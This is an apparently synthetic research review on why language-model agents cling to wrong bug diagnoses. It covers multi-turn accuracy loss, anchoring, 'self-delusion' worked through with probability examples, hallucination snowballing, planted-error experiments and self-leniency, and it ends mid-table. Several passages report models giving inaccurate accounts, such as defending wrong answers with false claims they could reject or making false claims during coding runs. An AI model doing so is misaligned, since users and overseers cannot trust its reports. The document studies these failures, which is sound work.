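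In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when facts arrive one at a time. They split complete tasks from existing tests, including programming and arithmetic, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later turns reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the last turn reveals that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the last turn has to change its answer to five.

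Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when a task was split across multiple turns than when it was given all at once. The same pieces sent in a single message produced about 95% of the original score, so the splitting itself did little damage. Models did worse even with only two turns. Their best attempts were only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Reasoning models, which write out extended thinking before they answer, lost about as much as the others.

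Laban and colleagues identify several likely causes. Models proposed complete solutions too early, filling in missing details with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on their earlier wrong answers and produced bloated solutions as they tried to fit in new requirements. The models also tended to give the first and last turns too much weight relative to those in between.

A follow-up experiment bears more directly on the role of what the model has already written. After the usual turn-by-turn conversation, the user restated every piece in one final message, so the model had everything it needed in one place. Scores recovered only partly:

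| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all restated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The final message contained the full task, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from the conversation before it. The experiment does not separate the effects of the model's earlier answers, the user's messages and the added length. It also differs from debugging because the model had to wait for the user to supply facts, while an agent with a failing test can usually get the next fact itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

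Riddell and colleagues looked for a similar habit in diagnosis, which they call anchoring. It is one of 16 reasoning failures in their taxonomy, which has three groups: procedural breakdowns, such as repeating the same plan; errors specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reported the problem; and general reasoning faults, which include anchoring and invented evidence. Another model, GPT-5, labeled 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these and reported very high agreement.

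A model is labelled as anchoring if it considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause, although it had the chance to explore. Because the label measures how widely a model looked, it could also apply to an agent that correctly spotted the cause at once. Anchoring describes how a false diagnosis might start. A separate label, failure to update, describes how one might last, and applies when a model keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it.

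Anchoring and other faults that affect a whole session were more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models. On average, though, the most common failures were in individual hypotheses, such as weak evidence or a cause that came after its supposed effect. The task may have reduced anchoring because, unlike an ordinary debugging session, it required three possible causes in every answer.

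Correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common when anchoring was present, and at least 45% less likely in relative terms. Failure to update had a similarly strong association with wrong answers. Neither result shows causation, because a difficult fault could make a model both anchor and fail. GPT-5 could also see the correct answer when it applied the labels. It was instructed not to mark a failure merely because the model's answer was wrong, but seeing the correct answer could still have influenced its labels.

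### The right function and the wrong fix

A wrong location explains only part of why agents fail. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, compared 16,758 trajectories with the fixes that developers had actually made. The runs came from seven models and three agent designs: SWE-Agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, which can use only shell commands. Kim and colleagues sorted each failure by the earliest stage at which the agent missed more than half of the relevant code. For GPT-5 in SWE-Agent, the failures divided like this on two sets of real bugs:

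| What happened in the failed run | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | PolyBench Verified (four languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened too few of the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but saw too few of the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Saw the functions but edited too few of them | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited at least half of the right functions, but the fix failed | 68.1% | 31.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the five more capable models reached and edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failures with SWE-Agent and OpenHands. With LiveSWEAgent, three of the five showed a similar pattern, while two Qwen models built for programming more often failed earlier. On PolyBench Verified with SWE-Agent, the same five models reached the right functions in only 21% to 33% of failures, and most of the rest never found the relevant code. Tunnel vision may therefore matter much more in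 some kinds of work than in others. The criterion for reaching the right functions is also generous, since half of them is enough, and Kim and colleagues classify 17.6% of these SWE-Agent failures on SWE-bench Verified as edits to the wrong function in the right file.

An agent can find the right function and still misunderstand the bug. Throughout the astropy session, Gemini worked in the right file with a false account of what the code did. *DistDebug-Bench* reviewed 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that missed every marked block. Four of them explained the failure correctly but placed the fault somewhere else a fix might plausibly go, and the other 16 were wrong or incomplete. Checking only the location can therefore miss a false diagnosis and occasionally mark a correct one as false.

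Kim and colleagues further divided the 914 SWE-Agent failures in the last row of their sorting, which span all seven models on SWE-bench Verified. About a third had the right location but the wrong logic, and many false diagnoses probably fall into this group. The largest group, at 39.7%, is what they call coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the correct code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. Usually the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived. This was more common in longer runs, though repeated editing also makes a run longer. Their method compares edits, not the agents' stated reasons, so it cannot show how many of these agents were following a false theory.

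In five runs, the agent wrote a fix identical to the developers' own and later overwrote it. Kim and colleagues ran the original tests on the five lost fixes, and all five passed. Whatever led the agents to overwrite these fixes happened after they had solved the problem, so the mistake that ruins a session can come late.

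## Why a model can mistake its own claim for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a mathematical reason why rereading its own guess about a bug might make an agent more confident in that guess, even though it should not.

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. Someone who states the cause of a bug has often seen things that the text leaves out, such as a debugger's output or a server slowing down under load. The statement is therefore evidence about the bug, and a model that predicts such text well learns to use it that way. When the model writes the same statement itself, no such observation supports it, but the words in the context are the same, so the model may draw the same conclusion from them. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues,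 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". With its own guess now in the context, the model infers that Maxwell is the author and bases later text on that.

### Seeing and doing

The smallest example in *Shaking the foundations* has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that watches many rounds, without being told where the prize is, correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model then has to choose a box itself, it has no information, so it picks at random. If it treats its own choice like an expert's, it becomes certain that whichever box it picked contains the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

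The model has confused seeing an action with performing it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. Someone who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the rain, but someone who decides to run it for ten minutes does not. The probability of a slippery pavement is written p(slippery | ten minutes) in the first case, called conditioning, and p(slippery | do(ten minutes)) in the second, called intervention.

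In debugging, let *θ* be the hidden cause of the bug, *a* a statement about the cause, and *o* a later observation. A reader who takes the statement as an expert's should believe in each cause in proportion to

p(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ p(*θ*) × p(*a* | *θ*) × p(*o* | *θ*, *a*).

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1 across all possible causes. The three factors are how likely the cause was at the start, how likely an expert would be to make the statement if this were the cause, and how well the cause predicts the observation. If the model made the statement itself, without knowing the cause, the correct formula is

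p(*θ* | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ p(*θ*) × p(*o* | *θ*, *a*).

The middle factor drops out because the model would have been just as likely to make the statement whatever the cause. The last factor remains, so an agent can still learn from the effects of its actions. If it clears a cache and the failure disappears, that result is evidence about the cache, but the agent's own statement that the cache is at fault is not.

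### A cache fault or a race condition

Suppose a program sometimes returns outdated data. The cause is either a cache fault, in which the program reuses an old stored copy, or a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Before the agent investigates, the probability is 0.3 for the cache and 0.7 for the race. In the model's training text, experts wrote "it is the cache" with probability 0.9 when the cache was the cause and 0.2 when a race was the cause.

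The model now writes "it is the cache" as a guess. If it conditions on the sentence, the weight for the cache is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the weight for the race is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The cache's share is 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66. A second such sentence, counted as independent of the first, takes it to 0.90. Then the agent finds a log line that is three times likelier under a race:

| What is in the context | Belief in the cache if the model counts its own sentences | Belief in the cache if it gives them no weight |
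|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One "it is the cache" | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| A second "it is the cache" | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The log line | 0.74 | 0.125 |

The model has read the log line correctly and lowered its confidence by the right factor. It still favours the wrong cause because it gives its own two sentences more weight than the only real evidence in the session.

Each sentence that names the cache as the cause also makes the model more likely to write another. The probability that it writes "it is the cache" is 0.41 at the start, 0.66 after the first such sentence, and 0.83 after the second.

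Counting the second sentence as independent evidence exaggerates the effect. Experts repeat themselves too, so a good predictor would learn to give a repetition less weight. But even if the model gave the repetition no weight, it would assign the cache explanation a probability of 0.39 after the log line, about three times the correct figure.

A model that keeps restating its diagnosis can grow more confident as contrary evidence arrives. If each restatement multiplies the odds that the cache is the cause by 4.5, and each contrary log line divides them by 3, then each pair raises the odds by half. After five such pairs, the model would assign the cache diagnosis a probability of 0.76, when the probability based on the log lines alone would be about 0.002.

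Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with the same structure. A player chooses among five slot-machine arms for twenty rounds. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model had learned from an expert who chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the model treated its own choices as evidence of which arm was best, choosing an arm multiplied that arm's odds against any other by six. A round without a payout divided those odds by only three, so they doubled even when the arm lost. In one run the model chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, though it paid only five times. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of three such runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms early on, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly choosing the best arm.

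### When the effect should appear

Self-delusion requires a fact that the experts knew but that is missing from the model's context. In the cache example, experts write the sentence more often when it is true because they have seen something that distinguishes a cache fault from a race. If the context already contains everything they saw, the sentence adds no information, and conditioning on it does not change the probability the model assigns to a cache fault.

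Between these extremes, Ortega and colleagues expect a small effect when observations reveal a lot about the hidden fact, and a large one when observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more. A debugging agent usually can collect more. If it found a log line that was a hundred times more likely if the cause were a race than if it were the cache, its belief that the cache was the cause would fall from 0.90 to 0.08, despite the two sentences it had written. The risk is greatest when an agent has weak evidence and keeps writing about the cause without running a test that could settle it.

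Gemini's astropy session fits the condition. Gemini wrote that a class inherits from BaseWriter, but the terminal had cut that part of the file from its context. A programmer who wrote the same thing would normally have read the class. GPT-5 re-read the file, so it had the information a programmer would normally have. This is only a plausible reading of one session, since Gemini might have misread the later errors for other reasons.

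The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that a model that imitates people can go wrong in a similar way if it sees everything they see but reasons less well. An expert might read two functions and work out that they can collide, but a model that reads the same functions and cannot follow the timing is still guessing when it writes "it is a race". According to the post, the model in effect picks a value for the missing fact and acts as confidently as if it had observed it, without showing the user that it guessed.

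An agent should ignore its own statements only when they are guesses. A statement can also record the result of a long calculation, or the contents of a file that compaction has since removed from the context, and ignoring it would lose that information. The agent therefore needs to know which statements are based on something it saw.

### Can training remove the effect?

The main objection is that current agents learn from their own attempts at tasks as well as from predicting expert text. Douglas and colleagues argue that training a model on its own actions and their results removes the delusion.

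The cache example shows why this could work. Suppose the model guesses the cause in many practice sessions and then learns the actual cause. Because it guesses blindly, it will have written "it is the cache" in 41% of the sessions with a cache fault and in 41% of those with a race, so the sentence isn't evidence for either cause over the other. A model that has learned this can read its own sentence and keep its estimate at 0.30.

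Douglas and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which a player flips one of a padlock's 15 switches per turn until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so their final flips always opened the lock. A small model trained on their games learned to expect success after its own final flips, though it could only guess the last five digits. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with failures marked as failures. This reduced its overconfidence. The gap between its predictions of success and the real outcomes, where zero means perfect agreement, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still lacked the last five digits, so it found the code about as often as before, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3%.

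This remedy is more practical than the one in *Shaking the foundations*, which needs an expert present during training. In that method, the model acts, the expert shows what they would have done at that point, and training corrects the model accordingly. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert, because a recording doesn't show what would have followed if the model had acted differently.

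The padlock result may not carry over fully to debugging. The game always shows whether the lock opened, whereas training on software tasks often checks only the final code. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that nearly all successful coding runs contain at least one false claim, so rewarding success can also reward runs in which the agent was overconfident. *causal confusion as an argument against the scaling*, a post about models that learn misleading correlations, warns that further training might replace these correlations with new misleading ones that happen to work on the new data. The post leaves open whether training through live interaction would be enough to prevent this.

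In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu makes the stronger claim that, for models of the GPT-3.5 generation, training on human ratings reduces the errors that build up when a model reads its own text but does not explicitly address the confusion between doing and seeing. This does not fully answer Douglas and colleagues, since training on the model's own results could remove the confusion without addressing it explicitly. But what the training reveals does matter, because a person who rates a single reply may never find out whether its diagnosis was correct.

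Experiments with language models give the objection partial support. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a slot-machine game with a history of earlier choices. The smallest model made the most frequent choice in the history 96% of the time, however low its reward, while the largest of the three did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from learning by imitation, and they found that training the models with rewards on their own play made them try more of the options. This is indirect evidence about self-delusion, because a model can copy a choice without believing that it is good.

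To discount its own statements, a model also has to recognise them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models trained as assistants implicitly recognise their own text. Each of five models was more certain about the next word when reading its own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same prompts. The effect grew with model size and was absent in models that had only learned to predict text. Large assistants therefore have a signal that could help them discount their guesses, but in this study it came with more confidence about wording. A model can be confident about its next word and still be uncertain about its diagnosis. G. and Lindsey did not test agents whose own text alternates with logs and files, and none of their models was close to the current frontier.

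### What evidence would decide

Researchers could measure how much weight a current agent gives to its own guesses by running many copies of a session from the same point, where the evidence leaves two causes open. By chance, some copies would blame the cache and others a race condition. The researchers would then give every copy the same log line and compare the copies' beliefs about the cause. If agents treat their guesses as evidence, the copies that blamed the cache should believe in it more than the others do. If agents have learned to discount their guesses, the two groups should agree. The researchers would have to compare copies that reasoned similarly before guessing, because useful reasoning could also make the groups' beliefs differ.

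Letting the agent write its own guess avoids the risk that it will trust a planted diagnosis less. Researchers can alter a model's output as it writes, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) does by replacing every "the" with another word. But G. and Lindsey found that models become less certain when the opening of a reply differs from what they would have written, and can sometimes report that someone else supplied it.

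The experiment would also have to measure belief separately from action, because an agent that keeps working on the cache may no longer believe that the cache is at fault. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small maze described in text. When they gave it reasoning copied from a different decision and forced it to move, its move followed the copied reasoning, even though the maze was fully visible. In three other cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Okcu and colleagues estimate beliefs by questioning the model separately from the task and by reading its internal activity, and both methods could be adapted to a debugging session.

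Two further comparisons would test the explanation. In the first, the context in half of the sessions would include everything an expert would have seen. Self-delusion should shrink or disappear in those sessions, but a simple habit of sticking to earlier statements should not. The second would compare the same model at successive stages of its training. If Douglas and colleagues are right about full-size models, the weight the model gives to its own guesses should fall as it trains on the results of its own work.

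## Experiments on whether earlier errors cause later ones

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, introduced the idea that a model may defend a wrong answer with claims that it could itself recognise as false. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, chosen so that a wrong answer would need a particular kind of false claim to support it:

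| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (All were primes between 1,000 and 20,000) | Yes | A false factorisation |
| Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | No | A senator who did not do both |
| Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? | No | A flight that does not exist |

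ChatGPT began 98% of its replies with yes or no and explained afterwards, and GPT-4 did so in 96% of its replies. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first word was often a guess, because such a model cannot reliably work out these answers in the single step it takes to produce one word. ChatGPT was right only 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%.

Zhang and colleagues took the false claim from the explanation of each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 had written that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When they asked whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The correct answer to these follow-up questions was usually "no", so a general tendency to say no may have raised both figures.

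Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. This suggests that committing to an answer early caused many of the errors. But when GPT-4 reasoned first and still answered wrongly, about 95% of those wrong responses included a claim that it could reject separately, so an error in the middle of the reasoning could also lead to later ones.

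The stale cache in the shop example is like the false factorisation, since the agent needs it only because of what it has already said. But Zhang and colleagues studied single replies, in which no new evidence arrived after the first mistake. To find out whether errors also spread across the turns of a session, researchers first need to know how many errors to expect without any spread.

### The baseline of independent errors

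If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, it gets *n* steps right in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 50 steps without an error with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) also solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s*, which is about ln *s* / ln *p*. A model therefore has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

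Long tasks therefore fail more often than short ones even if no error causes another. Self-conditioning is a different effect, in which a model's error rate rises because it sees its earlier errors. It cannot change the chance of a perfect run, because it begins only after the first error. If the error rate in the 50-step example rose from 1% to 10% after the first error, the chance of a perfect run would still be 0.61, but the expected number of errors would rise from 0.5 to about 1.4. The effect matters most in work such as debugging, where an agent can make a mistake and still succeed if it recovers.

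Real runs often depart from the baseline. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Earlier errors, harder late steps or a longer context could each explain the drop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a less gradual pattern in a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection with the context filling up. This is evidence against context length as the main cause, but it does not show that earlier errors were responsible.

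### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues separated the effects of length and earlier errors with a simple task. The model received a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one slip did not automatically make every later turn wrong.

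Most of the models had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn when they answered without reasoning beforehand. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why accuracy declined over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, any decline since turn 1 had to come from the longer context. Any difference between equally long histories with different shares of wrong answers had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so earlier errors reduced the models' accuracy, as did the longer context.

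Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the planted error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a history full of wrong sums.

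Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a related trend in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more reliable overall. After a true claim, the next claim was false 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. The ratios imply rates of about 80% and 50% after a false claim. Chakrabarti compared claims only within answers that contained both true and false ones, to account for some topics being harder than others. But neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure detail, so a common cause could still explain part of the trend.

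Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in existing records of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. In one of the categories they counted, which is close to a false diagnosis, the agent notices a failure but blames the wrong cause because of what it wrote earlier. These percentages come from reading annotated records without changing the history, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiments with planted errors.

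### When thinking first helps

When the Qwen3 models could think before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier totals. All the words the user had named were still in the context, so a model could work out the new total without relying on the old ones. Training that rewards correct results may also have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Merely prompting Google's Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors, although in that test the researchers had to write the earlier reasoning themselves.

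Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that thinking did not prevent a whole wrong solution in the context from lowering accuracy. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two failed attempts, and told the models to check each attempt before solving the problem again. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On questions about code, Qwen3-32B scored 75.8% without a failed attempt and 54.9% with one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Cheng and colleagues tested only on mathematics, were much more robust. With one failed attempt, GPT-5's score changed by +1 to −6 points across four tests, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0 to −4.

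Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that the new solutions were still closer to the failed one than solutions written from scratch were. Results varied more between models when a model had recognised the error itself. Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

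The two experiments may have produced different results for Qwen3 because their contexts differed. Sinha and colleagues showed the models bare totals, which are easy to ignore. A failed solution contains reasons and intermediate steps, which a model must read closely if it has to check the solution. An agent's diagnosis usually includes reasons too, so it is more like the failed solution than the bare total.

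Sinha and colleagues also deleted the models' earlier thinking from the history before each turn. They suggest this may have helped protect the models from their earlier errors. Some coding agents, such as Codex, resend the model's earlier reasoning, so they may be less protected than the Qwen3 models were.

### Repeating the same mistake

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested what happens when a model sees a particular wrong answer, sometimes several times. They used ten models and ten tasks, and attributed the wrong answer either to the user or to the model's own earlier replies. The user never said that the answer was wrong but simply asked the question again. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed these average drops in accuracy:

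| Task | Wrong answer in the model's earlier replies | Wrong answer suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 36% | 45% |
| Spatial reasoning | 37% | 39% |

Averaging each row gives the study's headline drops of 40% and 38%. Only the middle column covers mistakes that appear to be the model's own. The programming figures come from problems that each model had failed on its first try, so they may overstate the effect on easier bugs.

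Nam and colleagues tested how repeating an earlier mistake affected three small open-weight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 10 to 42% after one mistake and by 24 to 62% after five copies of it. The models often copied the planted answer. On difficult science questions with four options, this was a randomly chosen wrong answer, so by chance it would account for about a third of wrong choices. It accounted for 45 to 87% of them after two copies, depending on the model, and 75 to 99% after ten.

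The models' answers also became more uniform, whether the planted answer was right or wrong. In a separate test, Nam and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an unusual but correct program as its previous five replies. On three of five problems, all 50 of its answers then used a single solution. Repetition therefore narrows a model's answers even when the repeated answer is correct.

An agent that restates its diagnosis at every turn creates similar repetition. The pigeonholing results would fit an agent that counts each restatement as evidence, as in the cache example, but they would also fit one that copies frequent text without believing it. The difference matters for debugging because an agent that only copies might still interpret a new log correctly.

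Nam and colleagues then tried to remove the effect with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They planted wrong answers in the practice problems, so a model earned the reward only if it resisted them. Across three small models, accuracy was 43% higher after the model's own apparent mistakes, and 60% higher after user mistakes, than with the same training without planted errors.

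The gains varied widely. When tested after three planted mistakes, Gemma 2 2B scored 4% on the difficult science questions after ordinary training and 34% after training that included planted errors. Random guessing would score 25%, so the training mainly stopped the model from following the planted answer. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on average on logical questions but improved considerably on questions about social situations.

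The training also did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that resisting a bad context only restores the ability the model had without it. An agent trained this way might look at a bug afresh, but it would still need the missing evidence. It would also have to be selective about which of its earlier statements it resists, because many are correct and it needs to build on them.

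### A counter that did not drift

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found that a model can work through hundreds of steps without its errors multiplying. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records per run. For each record, it wrote a line containing a counter, a code and the sum of two numbers, and its own lines stayed in the context. It also had to report any code it had seen before.

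The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, nor when Serval repeated the experiment on a second machine. Errors in the codes and sums stayed at around 0.4 to 0.5% per step on the first machine, although the data do not rule out a doubling late in the run. Only the reports of repeated codes clearly got worse, from 0.2% wrong per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run, so self-conditioning does not seem to be the whole explanation, though that comparison rests on only five late errors per machine.

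The model's counter had been correct throughout, so Serval planted an error to test how the model would handle one. Partway through each of 20 runs, Serval added 10 to the counter in the model's own last line. The model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When a message before every later record gave the correct value, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

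Continuing from the wrong counter is not a new error by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because the model still correctly adds one each time. The model inherits a mistake without becoming more likely to make others. A debugging agent can both inherit errors and make new ones. If it wrongly blames the time zone and then correctly works out which settings to change, it has inherited an error. If it also reads a routine startup warning as proof that the time zone is to blame, it has made a new one. Only the new error meets the third part of the definition of a self-reinforcing diagnosis.

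Serval also tested whether a single correction would last. Irrelevant text before each record disrupted the counter in 15 of 20 runs. After one reminder of the correct value, the counter stayed correct for at least five steps in eight of those 15 runs, but later went wrong again in four of the eight. When Serval repeated the reminder before every record, no run had a counter error. The experiment was small, and a counter is far simpler than a theory about a bug, but the results suggest that one correction may not outweigh a long history of wrong statements.

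### What carries over to debugging

In most of these tasks, nothing outside the model shows that an earlier answer was wrong. A debugging agent can run a test. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, examined how much this helps small programming models, using 378 short Python tasks. When a model's first program failed, it had up to eight more attempts. Verma varied what it saw before each one:

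| What the model saw | Solved, 1.5B model | Solved, 3B model | Solved, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to explain the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The comparison between the first two rows is a removal test for the failed program. The two smaller models scored six to seven points lower when they could see it. Adding two solved programs from other tasks had no measurable effect, so extra code in the context was not harmful in itself. Test output showing the failing input, the expected value and the actual value had no measurable benefit over a bare notice of failure. When the models could see their previous attempt, 33 to 68% of retries were almost identical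 to it, compared with 2 to 14% when they could not.

Asking for an explanation of the failure reduced this copying. Stating a diagnosis can therefore make an agent less likely to copy its old code, though if the diagnosis is wrong, the agent may stick to that instead. Verma did not check whether the explanations were correct.

Seeing the failed program did less harm to models whose first attempts were better, and at 7 billion parameters the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The result may therefore be weak evidence about much stronger agents. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which found agents repeating a tool call they had just seen fail, also concerns small models.

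An early mistake can also corrupt the outside evidence. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value. The share of tasks that failed rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 157 of the 286 tasks that failed only with the change, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The tool had returned a result for the wrong query, much as the agent watching the release at Anthropic got a misleading zero by searching for the wrong error name. Such a result can support a false diagnosis even if the agent reads it correctly.

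Agents can also recover from errors in real debugging runs. In the coding runs that Wang and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-V3.2 guessed wrong about which function checked a server's rules, then found the right one in the next step by reading the existing tests. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 60% more false claims than DeepSeek-V3.2 but solved 64 of 100 tasks, compared with 43. The two runs with the most false claims, 128 each, both succeeded. These results suggest that not every false claim makes the rest of a session much less reliable.

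A small share of false claims still caused much of the harm. Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect fixes to false claims, but only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed runs was responsible. *Failure as a Process* found a similar concentration in how agents respond to errors. Agents repeatedly repaired the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs, but these repairs accounted for 39% of all wasted execution. In debugging, the danger seems to come more from an occasional wrong diagnosis that the agent keeps acting on than from a steady build-up of errors.

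### Evidence from newer models

*PHRBench* (October 2026) tested 18 models on science and programming questions with a false statement in the prompt. Accuracy averaged 7.7 points lower than with a true statement. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%, and models rarely both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer. The models did not write the false statements themselves. The difference may also exaggerate the harm, because the true statements may have helped. GPT-5.2's replies averaged only about 45 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for visible reasoning. GPT-5 lost far less accuracy in the mathematics tests by Cheng and colleagues, where it could think at length. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but being newer evidently does not make a model immune.

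*PHRBench*, Nam and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues did not test any of the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied included two open-weight models from August and September 2026, but those runs had no errors planted in their histories. Xiao and Yu's fabricated search histories affected most of the models they tested and are closer to what a debugging agent would see.

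## Whether models judge their own earlier output too leniently

The experiments with planted mistakes don't establish why an error persists. It may persist because it is plausible enough to mislead any reader, or because it is presented as the model's own. In the shop example, the late timestamp could have misled anyone, but the agent might also question its own time-zone explanation less than it would question the same explanation from a colleague.

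Researchers separate the effect of a text's content from that of its apparent authorship by showing a model the same text, labeled once as its own earlier turn and once as someone else's. If the model treats both copies alike, the content explains why the error persists. If it is more lenient with the copy labeled as its own, apparent authorship matters too.

Comparing how a model judges its own text with how it judges the user's is an awkward test of leniency, because models tend to defer to users. In the programming tasks that Nam and colleagues used, a planted wrong answer did more harm when the user had suggested it than when it appeared in the model's own replies. The models may not have been lenient with themselves, or their deference to the user may have outweighed the leniency. Attributing the text to another model or a tool, or hiding the text altogether, is more informative.

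### An answer shown, hidden or credited to another model

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this without a tool. The researchers asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer in a second prompt. That prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", which hid the answer because the model has no memory of it apart from the text. The prompt also reported advice from a second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and stated how accurate that model was. The second model did not exist, so the researchers could choose its advice and accuracy.

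The main subject was Google's Gemma 3 12B. It changed its answer much less often when it could see it:

| Test | Changed when the answer was visible | Changed when the answer was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
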